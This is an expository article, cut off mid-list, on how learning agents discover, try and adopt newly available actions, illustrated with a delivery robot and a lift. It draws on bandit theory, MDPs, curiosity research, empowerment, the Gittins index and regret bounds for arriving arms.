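# How Agents Explore Newly Available Actions

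## Basic terms for agents whose actions change

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses among actions. The actions available to it often change while it works. Engineers may fit a robot with a new gripper, a shop may add products that its recommendation program could suggest, or a programmer may give a software assistant another tool. Each change raises the question of whether and how the agent will start using its new actions. For example, a delivery robot carries parcels from the ground floor of a building to the floor above. It drives up a ramp, and each trip takes 10 minutes. Then a lift opens that would cut the trip to 6 minutes. The ramp still works and every parcel still arrives, so nothing prompts the robot to reconsider its route.

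The robot's *action set* is everything it can do at a given time. Riding the lift is a *newly available action*, which the robot could not take yesterday but can take today, whether or not it knows this. Driving up the ramp is a *familiar action*, which the robot could already take and has experience with. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation, and this robot's policy is to use the ramp. *Reward* is a number that the agent receives as it acts, and its designers build it to collect as much reward as possible over time. Here the reward could be −1 for each minute of the trip, so a ramp trip earns −10 and a lift trip would earn −6.

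If no trip affects the next, the robot faces a *bandit problem*, in which it repeatedly chooses among actions ("arms", after the levers of slot machines) and can learn their average rewards only by trying them. Usually the outcome of a trip also depends on changing conditions, such as the battery's charge and which floor the lift is on. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) covers such cases with a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that an action's effect depends only on the present state, so the state has to include whatever matters about the past. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that an agent uses to learn a policy for an MDP by trial and error.

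Any such learner has to divide its time between *exploitation*, acting on what it already knows to work, and *exploration*, acting to learn what actions do. A robot that only exploits will keep using the ramp after the lift becomes available, because the ramp still works as well as before, and it will never learn that it loses 4 minutes on every trip.

### Kinds of change

*Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes by comparing the action set before, $A$, with the set after, $A'$. In an expansion, the agent keeps all its actions and gains at least one ($A \subset A'$), as when the lift opens. In a contraction, it only loses actions ($A \supset A'$), as when the ramp closes for repairs. In a partial change, it loses some actions, gains others and keeps the rest. This happens if the ramp closes on the day the lift opens, since the robot can still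 drive along the corridor. In a complete change, it keeps none of its actions, which would take something like moving the robot's software into a different machine. The paper's own example is a grasping robot that starts with two fingers and then receives four, or loses one.

An agent tends to discover lost actions without exploring, since the robot will meet a closed ramp on its next trip, but it may not discover new actions this way. In *NovGrid*, a simulated grid world for testing how learners cope with sudden change, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) classify changes by how they affect the length of the best solution. A "barrier" makes the solution longer, a "shortcut" makes it shorter, and a "delta" leaves its length unchanged. One of their shortcuts is a locked door that becomes unlocked. An agent that has stopped exploring by then may keep fetching the key indefinitely.

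NovGrid also shows that an agent can gain a possibility while its list of actions stays fixed, because Balloch and colleagues let an action that used to have no effect begin to have one. The lift is a similar case. The robot could always send "forward" to its motors in front of the lift, but until this morning that only pressed it against closed doors. Whether one says that the action set has grown or that an old action has started to work depends on how finely one distinguishes actions. The term "newly available action" covers both descriptions.

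Changes also differ in how the agent can learn about them. A change is *announced* if someone tells the agent about the new action, *visible* if the agent could notice the action in its normal observations, and *hidden* if the agent must search to find it.

Announcements of new actions vary in how much information they include. In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020), the learner receives each new action as a bare label and must work out what the action does. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) instead uses a description of each new action to set the language model's initial weights, so that the model is about as likely to select the action as it would have been to write out the description. For the delivery robot, a bare label would be "route 2 now exists", while a description would be "there is a lift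 by the east door, and it takes 6 minutes".

A lift is a visible change if its open doors appear in the robot's ordinary camera picture. The same lift is a hidden change for a robot that steers by a stored map and a bumper, so visibility depends on both the change and the agent's senses. In one hidden change from *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a door that used to open with a yellow key now opens only with a blue one. The picture stays the same, so the agent has to encounter the change to become aware of it.

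Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, give the agent a special "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged but may make the agent aware of another action it can take. The chance of success depends on how many undiscovered actions remain and how many searches have already failed. Failed searches can improve the odds, as when someone feeling for the power button on a new phone rules out one spot after another. They can also worsen the odds, as when a mathematician who has looked for a proof for years has growing reason to suspect that there is none. A failed search brings a lower reward than a successful one, if only because it has used up time. The model assumes that the agent suspects it is missing something. Halpern and colleagues observe that without that suspicion, the unknown actions play no part in the agent's problem.

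Agents can create some new actions themselves. Reinforcement learners can build "options", routines of several steps that they then select as if each were a single action, and Chandak and colleagues call these "in essence new actions". The agent could already have issued the same commands one by one, but it might never have found the sequence. Halpern and colleagues give the example of humanoid robots, most of which have more than 20 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). Designers can program a few useful sequences by hand, such as walking on level ground, but the robot has to find most of the others by exploring. It is therefore reasonable to call an option a new action, although it only makes good behaviour easier to find and doesn't improve the best behaviour the agent could achieve.

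### What an extra action is worth

For a single agent, an extra action cannot lower the best achievable reward. Write $V^*_A(s)$ for the highest expected total reward that any policy using only actions in $A$ can collect from state $s$. If $A \subseteq A'$, and the old actions keep their effects and rewards, then every policy for $A$ is also a policy for $A'$; it just never picks the new action. The best of a larger collection of policies is at least as good as the best of a smaller one, so

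$$V^*_{A'}(s) \ge V^*_A(s).$$

The robot can always keep using the ramp. The proviso about old actions matters. The word "single" also matters, because other agents may change their behaviour once the lift is open, which could make a robot that shares the corridor with them slower than before.

Exploring can reduce the reward an agent collects. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), Sutton ran three simulated learners through a maze that offered only a long path to the goal. After 3,000 steps a shortcut opened, and the long path stayed open. Two of the learners kept taking the long path. The one that found the shortcut had a *novelty bonus*, which is extra value credited to an action because it is new or little tried. In this case the bonus grew with the square root of the time since the learner had last tried the action. Before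 the shortcut opened, this learner earned reward at a slightly lower rate than the others because it kept rechecking moves that were worse than the path it knew, mostly without benefit. Sutton notes that if the maze had never changed, the bonus would have left the learner worse off in the end.

Whether a trial is worth its cost depends heavily on how long the agent will be around to use the result. Suppose the robot thinks there is a probability $p$ that the lift takes 6 minutes, and otherwise it takes 16. One ride settles the question, and $N$ trips remain, counting that ride. If the lift is good the robot saves 4 minutes on each of the $N$ trips. If it is bad the robot loses 6 minutes once and goes back to the ramp. Trying the lift pays on average when

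$$4Np > 6(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{3}{2N+3}.$$

With one trip left, the robot should be at least 60% confident in an unfamiliar lift before trying it. That threshold falls to 13% with ten trips left and 1.5% with a hundred. Ignoring the lift on the last run of the day may be reasonable, but ignoring it for a year is almost certainly a mistake unless a bad ride could do far more harm than losing a few minutes.

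Early uses of a new action can also go wrong through bad timing, even when the action is as good as it looks. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) gives a two-state example. In the home state, the agent can stay or go to a second state, for a reward of ½ either way. From the second state it can always return for a reward of 0, and with probability $p$ a better way back is open that gives a reward of 1. An agent that plans as if the better way were always open keeps making the trip and averages $(½ + p)/2$ per step, whereas staying at home gives ½. At $p = 0.2$ the agent averages 0.35, which is 30% less than it would have earned if the better way had never existed. The robot would make the same mistake if it kept driving to the far end of the building for a lift that is usually out of service.

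Balloch and colleagues describe a related trap, in which every "forward" command starts to move the agent two squares instead of one. The goal is now fewer steps away, but the old policy may navigate worse than before. The guarantee above doesn't strictly apply here, because the one-square move is no longer available.

### Discovery, trial and adoption

Three things must happen before the robot benefits from the lift. *Discovery* means that the agent notices the new action. *Trial* means that it uses the action at least once. *Adoption* means that it uses the action regularly where it is better.

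Each can fail while the one before it succeeds. The robot may never pass the lift, or may pass it with a camera set up to detect only obstacles. It may detect the open doors but still drive on to the ramp. This failure is fairly common in software. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted a documented command that would return the full solution to the task. On one benchmark, language-model agents (language models that work by issuing commands and reading the results) saw the documentation in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. The robot may also ride the lift only once, on a morning when the cabin is stuck upstairs and the trip takes 13 minutes. If it always picks the route with the lower average time, and the ramp averages 10 minutes, it will not try the lift again and learn that the first trip was unusually slow.

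Adoption also requires some judgement about when the new action is better. If a queue forms at the lift every day at noon, a robot that has adopted the lift takes the ramp at that time. A robot that took the lift on every trip would be using it regularly, but not only when it is better.

When an agent can discover an action only by using it, as with the blue key, discovery and trial are a single event, and a low rate of discovery may just reflect a low willingness to try things. When the steps are separate events, delivery times alone don't show which one failed. A robot takes 10 minutes a trip whether it never saw the lift, saw it and drove past, or gave up on it after a bad ride. Better sensors would help only the robot that never saw the lift.

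### Why standard methods leave this out

The usual mathematics starts from a list of actions specified in advance. Chandak and colleagues describe the action set of an MDP as fixed, whereas Boutilier and colleagues point out that standard formulations let the set differ from state to state and even vary over time. They say these formulations don't cover availability that varies at random, as when an advertisement drops out because its campaign has run out of money. Including the currently available actions in the state would cover this case, but it multiplies the number of states by up to $2^m$ for $m$ actions, which is about a million for 20 actions. Boutilier and colleagues avoid this growth by using the fact that the value of taking an available action does not depend on which others are available. The agent therefore needs only one ranking of the actions per state, and it takes the highest-ranked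 action available. The ranking must still include every action from the beginning, so it cannot cover an action nobody had thought of, such as taking a lift.

Learning programs have the same limit because of how they are built. A neural network that chooses among actions typically has one output for each, so it can't choose a new action until someone enlarges it. Chandak and colleagues describe the trivial solution, ignoring the new action, as "clearly myopic". They instead use a "lifelong MDP", whose action set grows over the agent's life. Pan and colleagues complain that work on continual learning (learning a sequence of tasks without losing the earlier ones) lets the world change but keeps the agent's abilities fixed. They propose "continual learning with dynamic capabilities", in which actions can also disappear.

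More exploration does not let an agent try actions missing from a fixed list, because exploring in the standard sense means trying actions on the list. It can help when an old command starts working without notice, as in the lift example, but only if the agent is still exploring at that point. Designers commonly reduce exploration as an agent improves, so a well-trained delivery robot may have almost stopped exploring by the time the lift opens.

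## How looking for opportunities differs from solving a set problem

A well-trained robot's reason to start exploring again depends on how its work is going when the lift opens. In a *blocked task*, the familiar actions fail. For example, the ramp closes for repairs, and the robot can't deliver anything until it finds another way up. In an *improvable task*, the familiar actions work but a new action would do better, as when the ramp stays open but the lift would save 4 minutes a trip. With *no task*, nobody has set a goal, as when the robot stands idle overnight with a full battery and the lift is open. *Opportunity-seeking* means finding and trying newly available actions in an improvable task or with no task, when no failure forces the agent to do so.

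| | Blocked task | Improvable task | No task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the exploration | A familiar action fails | The agent's own habit of checking, or a reason to check | Free time and some built-in tendency to explore |
| What directs it | The goal: any way upstairs | The goal and a standard to beat: 10 minutes | A general measure, such as how much of the building the robot has covered |
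| When it stops | Something works | Further checks would cost more than they are likely to save | A job arrives, or the battery runs low |
| What counts as success | The parcel arrives | Shorter trips, or good grounds for keeping the ramp | Better results on jobs that come later |

An agent that recovers well from failures can still miss better options. Suppose the ramp closes and the robot finds a service ramp behind the building that takes 14 minutes. Parcels arrive again, so the robot stops searching, although the lift would take 6 minutes. The task has changed from blocked to improvable, but the robot no longer has a failure prompting it to explore.

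Success is also harder to recognize when the agent isn't trying to fix a failure. If the robot tries the lift and it takes 16 minutes, the delivery went badly, but the exploration worked because the robot now has good reason to use the ramp. A night of exploring with no task may seem like a waste of electricity until the robot gets a job on the upper floor.

### Specific and diversive exploration

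Berlyne (1970) draws a related distinction between specific and diversive exploration in *Curiosidad y Exploracion*, the Spanish version of an article he published in *Science* in 1966. In specific exploration, an animal lacks a particular piece of information, finds the uncertainty uncomfortable, and turns to whatever could supply the answer. In diversive exploration, the animal seeks stimulation from any source that offers about the right amount of novelty, surprise, complexity or change. Berlyne uses "curiosity" only for the discomfort that drives specific exploration.

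Berlyne distinguished looking at something out of curiosity from looking at it for pleasure, and one of his experiments shows why. People saw two figures, one more complex than the other, and chose which to see again. They tended to choose the complex figure after looking for a second or less, and the simple one after three seconds or more. He thought a glimpse leaves curiosity unsatisfied, whereas a longer look satisfies it and lets people choose what they find pleasant.

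Specific exploration doesn't require a blocked task, and looking for opportunities can be either specific or diversive. A robot that has detected the lift's open doors but has no estimate of the travel time faces a specific question, even though nothing has gone wrong. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes specific curiosity as directed at something the learner knows it does not know, and as ending once the learner finds out. A robot that has no idea there might be a lift can't be curious about it in this sense, and only a broader search would bring it to the doors.

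Berlyne also found that high arousal can reduce interest in novelty. Rats injected with methamphetamine, which raises arousal, pressed a bar an average of 9.0 times in 15 minutes to produce a familiar change in the lighting and 3.9 times to produce a novel one. Rats injected with salt water averaged 4.8 presses for the familiar change and 11.7 for the novel one. He adds that hunger, pain, fear and noise make people less inclined to seek out novel or complex things. If this carries over to practical problems, how an animal acts while struggling with a blocked task could be a poor guide to what it explores when at ease.

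### Whether looking needs a drive of its own

An agent that maximises reward over many trips may need no separate drive to explore. It can recover the reward lost on one trial ride over the remaining trips, as in the earlier break-even calculation, so it tries the lift for the same reason that it delivers parcels. A novelty bonus would not improve this calculation and might distort it, as it did for Sutton's learner while the maze stayed the same. *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* similarly treats apparently different kinds of human curiosity as cases of one more general account.

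The argument holds only if the agent knows the lift is there, thinks it might be faster, expects to make enough further trips, and remembers how the first ride went.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether training on reward alone can produce this behaviour. They used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains one agent on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones. Their agent was a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict the value of each action from a record of earlier actions, observations and rewards. It received no bonus for exploring. It faced either a three-armed bandit or a grid maze with holes, in which reaching the goal in $t$ steps earned $1/t$. A new bandit or maze replaced the old one after each block of episodes.

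Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to depend on three conditions: recurring structure, memory and a long horizon. They removed these in turn. They shortened the blocks to remove recurring structure, and shortened the context (the stretch of earlier text available to the model, measured in word fragments called tokens) to remove memory. To remove the long horizon, they made training ignore any reward from later episodes. They scored agents on a scale where random actions earn 0 and an agent that already knows the answer earns 1.

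| Condition | Three-armed bandit | Grid maze |
|---|---|---|
| All three present (30 episodes per block on average, 1,024 tokens) | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 episodes per block | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 episodes per block | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 episode per block | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 256 tokens of memory | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 64 tokens of memory | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 32 tokens of memory | −0.05 | not reported |
| Later episodes ignored in training | no appreciable drop | 0.41 |

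With all three conditions, the agent did better on the bandit than Thompson sampling (0.61), a standard method that draws a plausible value for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Removing structure or memory reduced the score to about zero. Removing the long horizon hardly mattered in the bandit, which surprised Rentschler and Roberts. They suggest that the model's predictions vary with the details of its context in a way that imitates Thompson sampling's random draws, but acknowledge they have no theory to establish this.

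This is good evidence that ordinary reward can produce useful exploration, but we can learn less from it about the lift. All three arms were available from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would try a fourth arm that appeared halfway through a block. The training data also came from random actions, so the agent didn't have to find informative experience for itself. And like the delivery robot that settles for the ramp, the agent in some maze runs stopped exploring after reaching the goal early by luck, although a shorter path, if there was one, would have earned more.

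The opposing case starts from how designers train many agents. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel delivered, however long the trip takes. It then gets the same reward whether it uses the ramp or the lift, and looking for a lift can only waste effort or put the delivery at risk. A penalty for each minute makes looking worthwhile only if the robot can use what it finds. If every training run is a single trip through a new building, the time spent looking lowers the robot's reward, and most of the benefit would come on later trips that it never makes. Training strengthens behaviour that was rewarded, and a robot trained this way may never have been rewarded for looking.

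I expect defenders of both cases would agree that agents learn to look for opportunities when doing so increases their reward. They disagree about whether it does in ordinary training, and there is little evidence on that. The closest evidence comes from an agent that Rentschler and Roberts trained on blocks of one episode, which scored about zero. However, an agent that sees a bandit only once can't use what it learns about it. Thompson sampling, which explores by design, also scored about zero there (−0.07), so we can't tell from the score whether the trained agent had stopped looking or was looking without benefit. Counting how often it tried unfamiliar arms in longer blocks would settle that.

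### Objectives that need no set problem

Designers can also give an agent an objective it can pursue before it has a task. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into two phases. The agent first explores an MDP for a number of episodes without receiving any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to be as difficult as possible, and must compute a nearly optimal policy from the data it has already collected.

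For each state, the algorithm gives reward only for reaching that state and learns policies for getting there. On arrival, the agent picks an action at random. The algorithm then collects data by running a random mixture of these policies. The guarantee excludes states that every policy has at most a tiny probability of reaching, since they could hardly affect the total reward.

Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, and $\epsilon$ the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. Apart from logarithms and factors for episode length, the agent needs about $S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, compared with $SA/\epsilon^2$ if it knows the reward in advance. In a building with 100 states, preparing for any possible job therefore takes roughly 100 times as much exploration as preparing for one. Going from 10 actions to 11 adds only 10%. But if the lift opens after the first phase, the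 data contain no rides in it and the guarantee covers only policies that use the old actions, so the robot would have to explore again.

*Empowerment* measures how many distinguishable futures an agent's actions can reach. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity from the agent's actions to what its sensors later register, which is the most information that a choice of action can carry about the later observation:

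$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $S'$ is the later observation, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. When each action has only one possible outcome, this maximum is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach, as *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates.

Suppose the robot stands at a crossing where four moves lead to four distinguishable places. Its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The lift opens and leads to a fifth place, which raises empowerment to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. An engineer then adds a second button that calls the same lift to the same floor. The robot now has six actions but only five outcomes, so its empowerment stays at 2.32 bits. If it chose among the six actions equally often, its choices would carry only 2.25 bits, because it would take the lift twice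 as often as any other move. Empowerment avoids this loss because it is the maximum over all ways of dividing the choices among the actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of 100 actions that all have the same effect, for which empowerment is zero.

For deliveries, the lift's effect on empowerment depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Within 8 minutes, the robot can reach the upper landing only by lift, so the lift adds to its empowerment. If the robot looks far enough ahead to reach every part of the building by either lift or ramp, the lift adds nothing, even though it would still save 4 minutes a trip. A robot guided by empowerment can therefore miss a task it could improve.

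An agent driven by empowerment also has little reason to use its options. The usual strategy, described in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018), is to compute the empowerment of each state the agent could move to next and choose the highest. This could bring the robot to the lift doors and leave it there. The calculation needs a model of where each action leads, so it leaves out a lift the agent hasn't discovered. The amount of computation also grows quickly because, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out, the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Ten steps with four actions give about a million sequences, and a fifth action raises that to nearly ten million.

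An agent can also have many distinguishable futures without having useful ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) proves this with a small world in which a robot assistant determines which of a person's actions work. In one version, the person can only flip $m$ pixels on a board. In the other, the pixels do nothing, but the person can walk into any of $N$ rooms, each of which is a possible goal. If whole sequences of events over $T$ steps count as outcomes, empowerment is $T\log_2(m+1)$ in the first version and $\log_2(NT+1)$ in the second. With three pixels, four rooms and ten steps, empowerment is 20 bits for a person who can reach no goal and about 5.4 bits for one who can reach them all.

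The *maximum occupancy principle* rewards variety in what the agent does. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose an agent that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right].$$

The entropy $H$ measures the unpredictability of the agent's next action or of the state that follows it. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. Food and energy matter only because an agent that runs out of them can no longer act.

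In one simulation, the agent lived in four rooms with a food source in each. It visited all four rooms and went straight to food when its energy ran low. An agent rewarded for food and survival spent most of its time near one source, even though some of its moves were random. An empowerment agent alternated between the middle of a room and the food. All these agents already knew how their world worked, so the simulation compared how varied their behaviour was but didn't test how well they would discover an unknown action.

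Unlike empowerment, this objective favors adding a second lift button even if it does the same thing as the first. If only the entropy of the next action counts, the maximum is 2.32 bits with five actions and 2.58 with six, even if two of the six have the same effect. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that this preference for more actions disappears if one measures entropy relative to a default policy that picks every action equally often. Because the agent values variety for its own sake, it might also keep alternating between the ramp and the lift when the lift is always faster, rather than adopting the lift as its usual route.

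### Telling the explanations apart

We can distinguish a reward maximiser from an agent with its own drive to explore by changing what there is to gain. On the last trip of the robot's life, a reward maximiser should try the lift only if it expects that ride to be faster, whereas a novelty bonus like Sutton's doesn't depend on how many trips remain. Another test is a lift that goes only to a floor where nobody receives parcels. A reward maximiser that knows this will ignore the lift, but a robot with a large enough novelty bonus will ride it anyway. The duplicate button should tempt a robot that values untried or varied actions, but a robot that counts only outcomes should be indifferent to it once it knows what the button does.

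A robot that never tries the lift is harder to interpret. It might have judged the trial not worth the risk, or training might never have given it a reason to look. We can rule out the first explanation if the robot knows that it loses nothing by trying the lift and that it has a long run left. To test the second, we could train two copies on the same deliveries and let new routes open during training for only one of them. If only that copy later tries unfamiliar lifts, the difference is better explained by its experience that looking can be worthwhile than by a general ability to plan. The comparison also needs matched tasks, some where the usual route is blocked and some where it works but could be improved. Otherwise, a robot that can't operate the lift could be mistaken for one that saw no reason to.

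An agent with no set task may still be pursuing a goal. In *Reaching Into the Unknown*, Gozli and Dolcini (2018) argue that exploration always involves goals, which they arrange in a hierarchy from moving one's body up to getting home or being a good person. Someone who walks home by a new route still steers around corners on purpose, but may have only a vague higher goal, such as finding something interesting on the way. In the experiments they discuss, people who moved a dot around a screen with no target still had the goal of controlling the dot.

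On this view, the idle robot that drives into the lift has a definite goal (getting through the doors) and perhaps an unspecific one above it. The three formal objectives support the point, since each gives the agent something to maximise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that their agent "fabricates by itself a variety of goals and subgoals". But one can always attribute some vague aim to an explorer after the fact, so observing its behaviour could hardly prove Gozli and Dolcini wrong. It is more practical to define "no task" by what others have asked of the agent. This definition still distinguishes having no task from having an improvable one, because a robot with deliveries to make can compare one lift ride with the 10 minutes it takes by ramp, while an idle robot has no existing time to improve on.

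## Mathematical results on new and undiscovered actions

A robot that already has a working route may be told that it can also take a lift. It must then decide how many times to try the lift to find out whether it is better. If nobody tells the robot about the lift, it must decide how long to search for an improvement that may not exist. Most results on announced actions come from bandit problems, while the main results on hidden actions use Markov decision processes (MDPs) in which the agent doesn't know all of its actions.

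### When a trial pays

The earlier break-even calculation assumed that the agent learns all it needs from one lift ride. Usually outcomes vary between uses, so a few trials leave the agent unsure. Suppose a familiar arm gives a reward of 1 on 70% of choices and 0 otherwise, and the agent knows this from long experience. Someone then announces a new arm. The agent knows nothing about its success rate, so it starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The agent's rule is to try the new arm, return to the familiar arm for good at the first failure, and commit to the new arm for good after two successes in a row.

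With a uniform prior, an arm that has succeeded $s$ times in $n$ tries succeeds next time with probability $(s+1)/(n+2)$. The first trial therefore succeeds with probability 1/2. If it does, the second succeeds with probability 2/3, and after two successes the expected success rate is 3/4. With $N$ choices left, the agent gains or loses the following amounts compared with using the familiar arm throughout.

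| What happens | Probability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| The first trial fails | 1/2 | −0.7 |
| A success, then a failure | 1/6 | 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 |
| Two successes | 1/3 | 2 − 1.4 + 0.05(N − 2) |

Weighting each gain by its probability gives

$$-\frac{0.7}{2}-\frac{0.4}{6}+\frac{0.6+0.05(N-2)}{3}=\frac{N-15}{60}.$$

With 15 choices left, the rule earns the same average reward as staying with the familiar arm, and it earns more when more choices remain. With 100 left, it earns about 1.4 more on average than the 70 the familiar arm would bring. In two runs out of three, though, the agent returns to the familiar arm with slightly less reward than if it had never tried the new one.

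Under this rule, the agent has a 19% chance of permanently abandoning a new arm that succeeds 90% of the time, because a single failure in the first two trials is enough to rule it out. The agent also stays with the new arm if it fails right after the agent commits to it, even though that failure lowers its expected success rate to 3/5. The best rule that allows switching at any time does at least as well, because the agent could always choose to follow the simpler rule. This best rule can be found by working backwards from the last choice, and it makes the first trial worthwhile when at least 11 choices are left. A similar calculation gives the optimal solution of the three-choice novelty task described under the laboratory experiments.

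### Regret against the best available action

Comparing learning rules while actions arrive requires a standard that changes with the action set. Let $A_t$ be the set of arms available at choice $t$, $r_i$ the average reward of arm $i$, and $I_t$ the arm the agent picks. *Regret against the best available action* over $T$ choices is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{i\in A_t} r_i-r_{I_t}\Big).$$

Suppose an agent uses a 70% arm for 200 choices, and an 80% arm becomes available after the first 100. Its regret against the best available arm is zero for the first 100 choices and 10 for the next 100. The more common standard compares every choice with the best arm of the whole run, which gives a regret of 20, although the agent could not have avoided half of that. The first measure suits improvable tasks because it starts to rise when the better arm arrives, even if the agent's rewards stay the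 same.

The usual aim is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. If regret is linear, the agent keeps losing about the same amount per choice.

### Arms that keep arriving

Whittle (1981), in *Arm-Acquiring Bandits*, studied an agent that divides its effort among projects while new ones keep appearing. The agent discounts the future by a factor of $\gamma$ at each step. Whittle proved that the best policy for a fixed set of projects remains the best when projects keep arriving. This policy gives each arm a number, the Gittins index, and always uses the arm with the highest one:

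$$G(x)=\max_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}.$$

Here $x$ is what the agent knows about the arm, $r_t$ is the reward from using it at step $t$, and $\tau$ is the time at which the agent stops using it, which can depend on how the arm has performed. The index is the highest average reward the agent can expect from using the arm if it chooses the best time to stop.

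A familiar arm that succeeds 70% of the time has an index of 0.7. A new arm with a uniform prior has an index of about 0.70 if $\gamma=0.9$, 0.76 if $\gamma=0.95$ and 0.87 if $\gamma=0.99$. An agent that gives future rewards as much weight as $\gamma=0.99$ should therefore try the new arm before a familiar one that succeeds 86% of the time, even though it expects the new arm to have only a 50% chance of succeeding on the first trial.

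An arm's index depends only on that arm, so when a new arm arrives, the agent computes its index and leaves the others unchanged. The agent also doesn't need to hold back in case a better arm arrives later. The result requires that arrivals don't depend on what the agent does, arms don't change while unused, and the agent's priors are correct. It also doesn't bound the regret relative to the best available arm, which can be large even under the best policy if arms arrive faster than the agent can test them.

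Ghalme, Dhamal and colleagues (2020), in *Ballooning Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if the best arm is equally likely to arrive at any time. In their model, at most one new arm arrives per choice and no arm ever leaves. Their main example is a question-and-answer website, where each answer is an arm, showing it to a reader is a pull, and an upvote is a reward.

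The proof uses a case in which a new arm arrives at every step. One arm, equally likely to be any of them, gives a reward slightly more often than the others, for example 60% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 choices, this better arm is available for half the run on average, so an agent that never leaves its first arm misses about 500 rewards. Testing doesn't help much, because telling 60% from 50% takes about 100 pulls per arm and the agent could check only about 100 of the 10,000 arms. A longer run doesn't help either, because the number of arms grows with the number of choices.

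This negative result depends on many new arms arriving, as well as on when they arrive. If only one new arm arrives during the run, even at a random time, the agent can test it properly, and the reward it loses by testing becomes negligible if the run is long. This is the situation of a robot that gains one lift a year, but it may not be that of a busy website.

Standard methods can fail even if the best arm arrives first. One of them, UCB1, adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/k}$ to each arm's average reward, where $k$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it. An untried arm has an infinite bonus, so UCB1 pulls each new arm as soon as it arrives. If a worse arm arrives at every step, UCB1 pulls only new arms and never returns to the first one. The same kind of bonus helped Sutton's learner find a shortcut, but here it prevents the agent from exploiting any arm.

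### Conditions that make learning possible

Ghalme and colleagues get around their negative result by assuming that the best arm tends to arrive early. Their algorithm, BL-MOSS, applies an existing bandit method called MOSS only to arms that arrive in the first part of the run. If the probability that the best arm arrives after time $t$ is at most $e^{-\lambda t}$, regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T\log T}$. If the probability falls more slowly and is at most $t^{-\beta}$, the bound is $T^{(1+\beta)/(1+2\beta)}$, which is $T^{2/3}$ for $\beta=1$ and close to linear for small $\beta$.

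With a million choices, a new arm arriving at each one, and $\lambda=0.1$, the formula limits BL-MOSS to the first 50 arms. Ignoring the other 999,950 is sensible, because the chance that they include the best arm is less than 1%. Low regret therefore isn't always evidence of opportunity-seeking, since BL-MOSS achieves it here by ignoring almost every new action.

BL-MOSS also works if most arms arrive early. If each arm's quality is an independent draw from the same distribution, every arm is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the best arm has arrived by a given time equals the share of arms that have arrived. BL-MOSS requires as input the rate at which the chance of a late best arm falls, but Ghalme and colleagues show that a good enough estimate from past data still gives sublinear regret with high probability.

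They justify the assumption of early arrival by noting that users with high reputations tend to answer questions quickly. The assumption is less plausible for technology. Zheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Arriving Arms*, give the example of drugs for non-small cell lung cancer. The US regulator had approved one targeted drug or immunotherapy by 2003 and 36 by 2025, so a study limited to the treatments available in 2006 would have left out most of them.

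Another solution is to let each trial inform the agent about several arms. In *Graph Feedback Bandits on Similar Arms* (Qi, Guo and colleagues, 2025), pulling an arm also reveals the rewards of all arms whose averages are close to its own. For example, a robot's ride in one new lift might show how fast every lift of that model is. A new arm still arrives at every step, and the best one may arrive late, but the arms' averages are drawn independently from one distribution. If the agent knows which arms are similar, the more cautious of the paper's two algorithms has regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}\,\log T$, whether that distribution is normal or uniform. The less cautious algorithm has linear regret in the uniform case, so information about similar arms doesn't by itself guarantee sublinear regret.

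### Screening new arms

Zheng and colleagues don't assume early arrival or similarity, but instead limit the number of arrivals. Their algorithm, UCB-AA, works in rounds:

1. An arm that arrives during a round waits until the next one starts.
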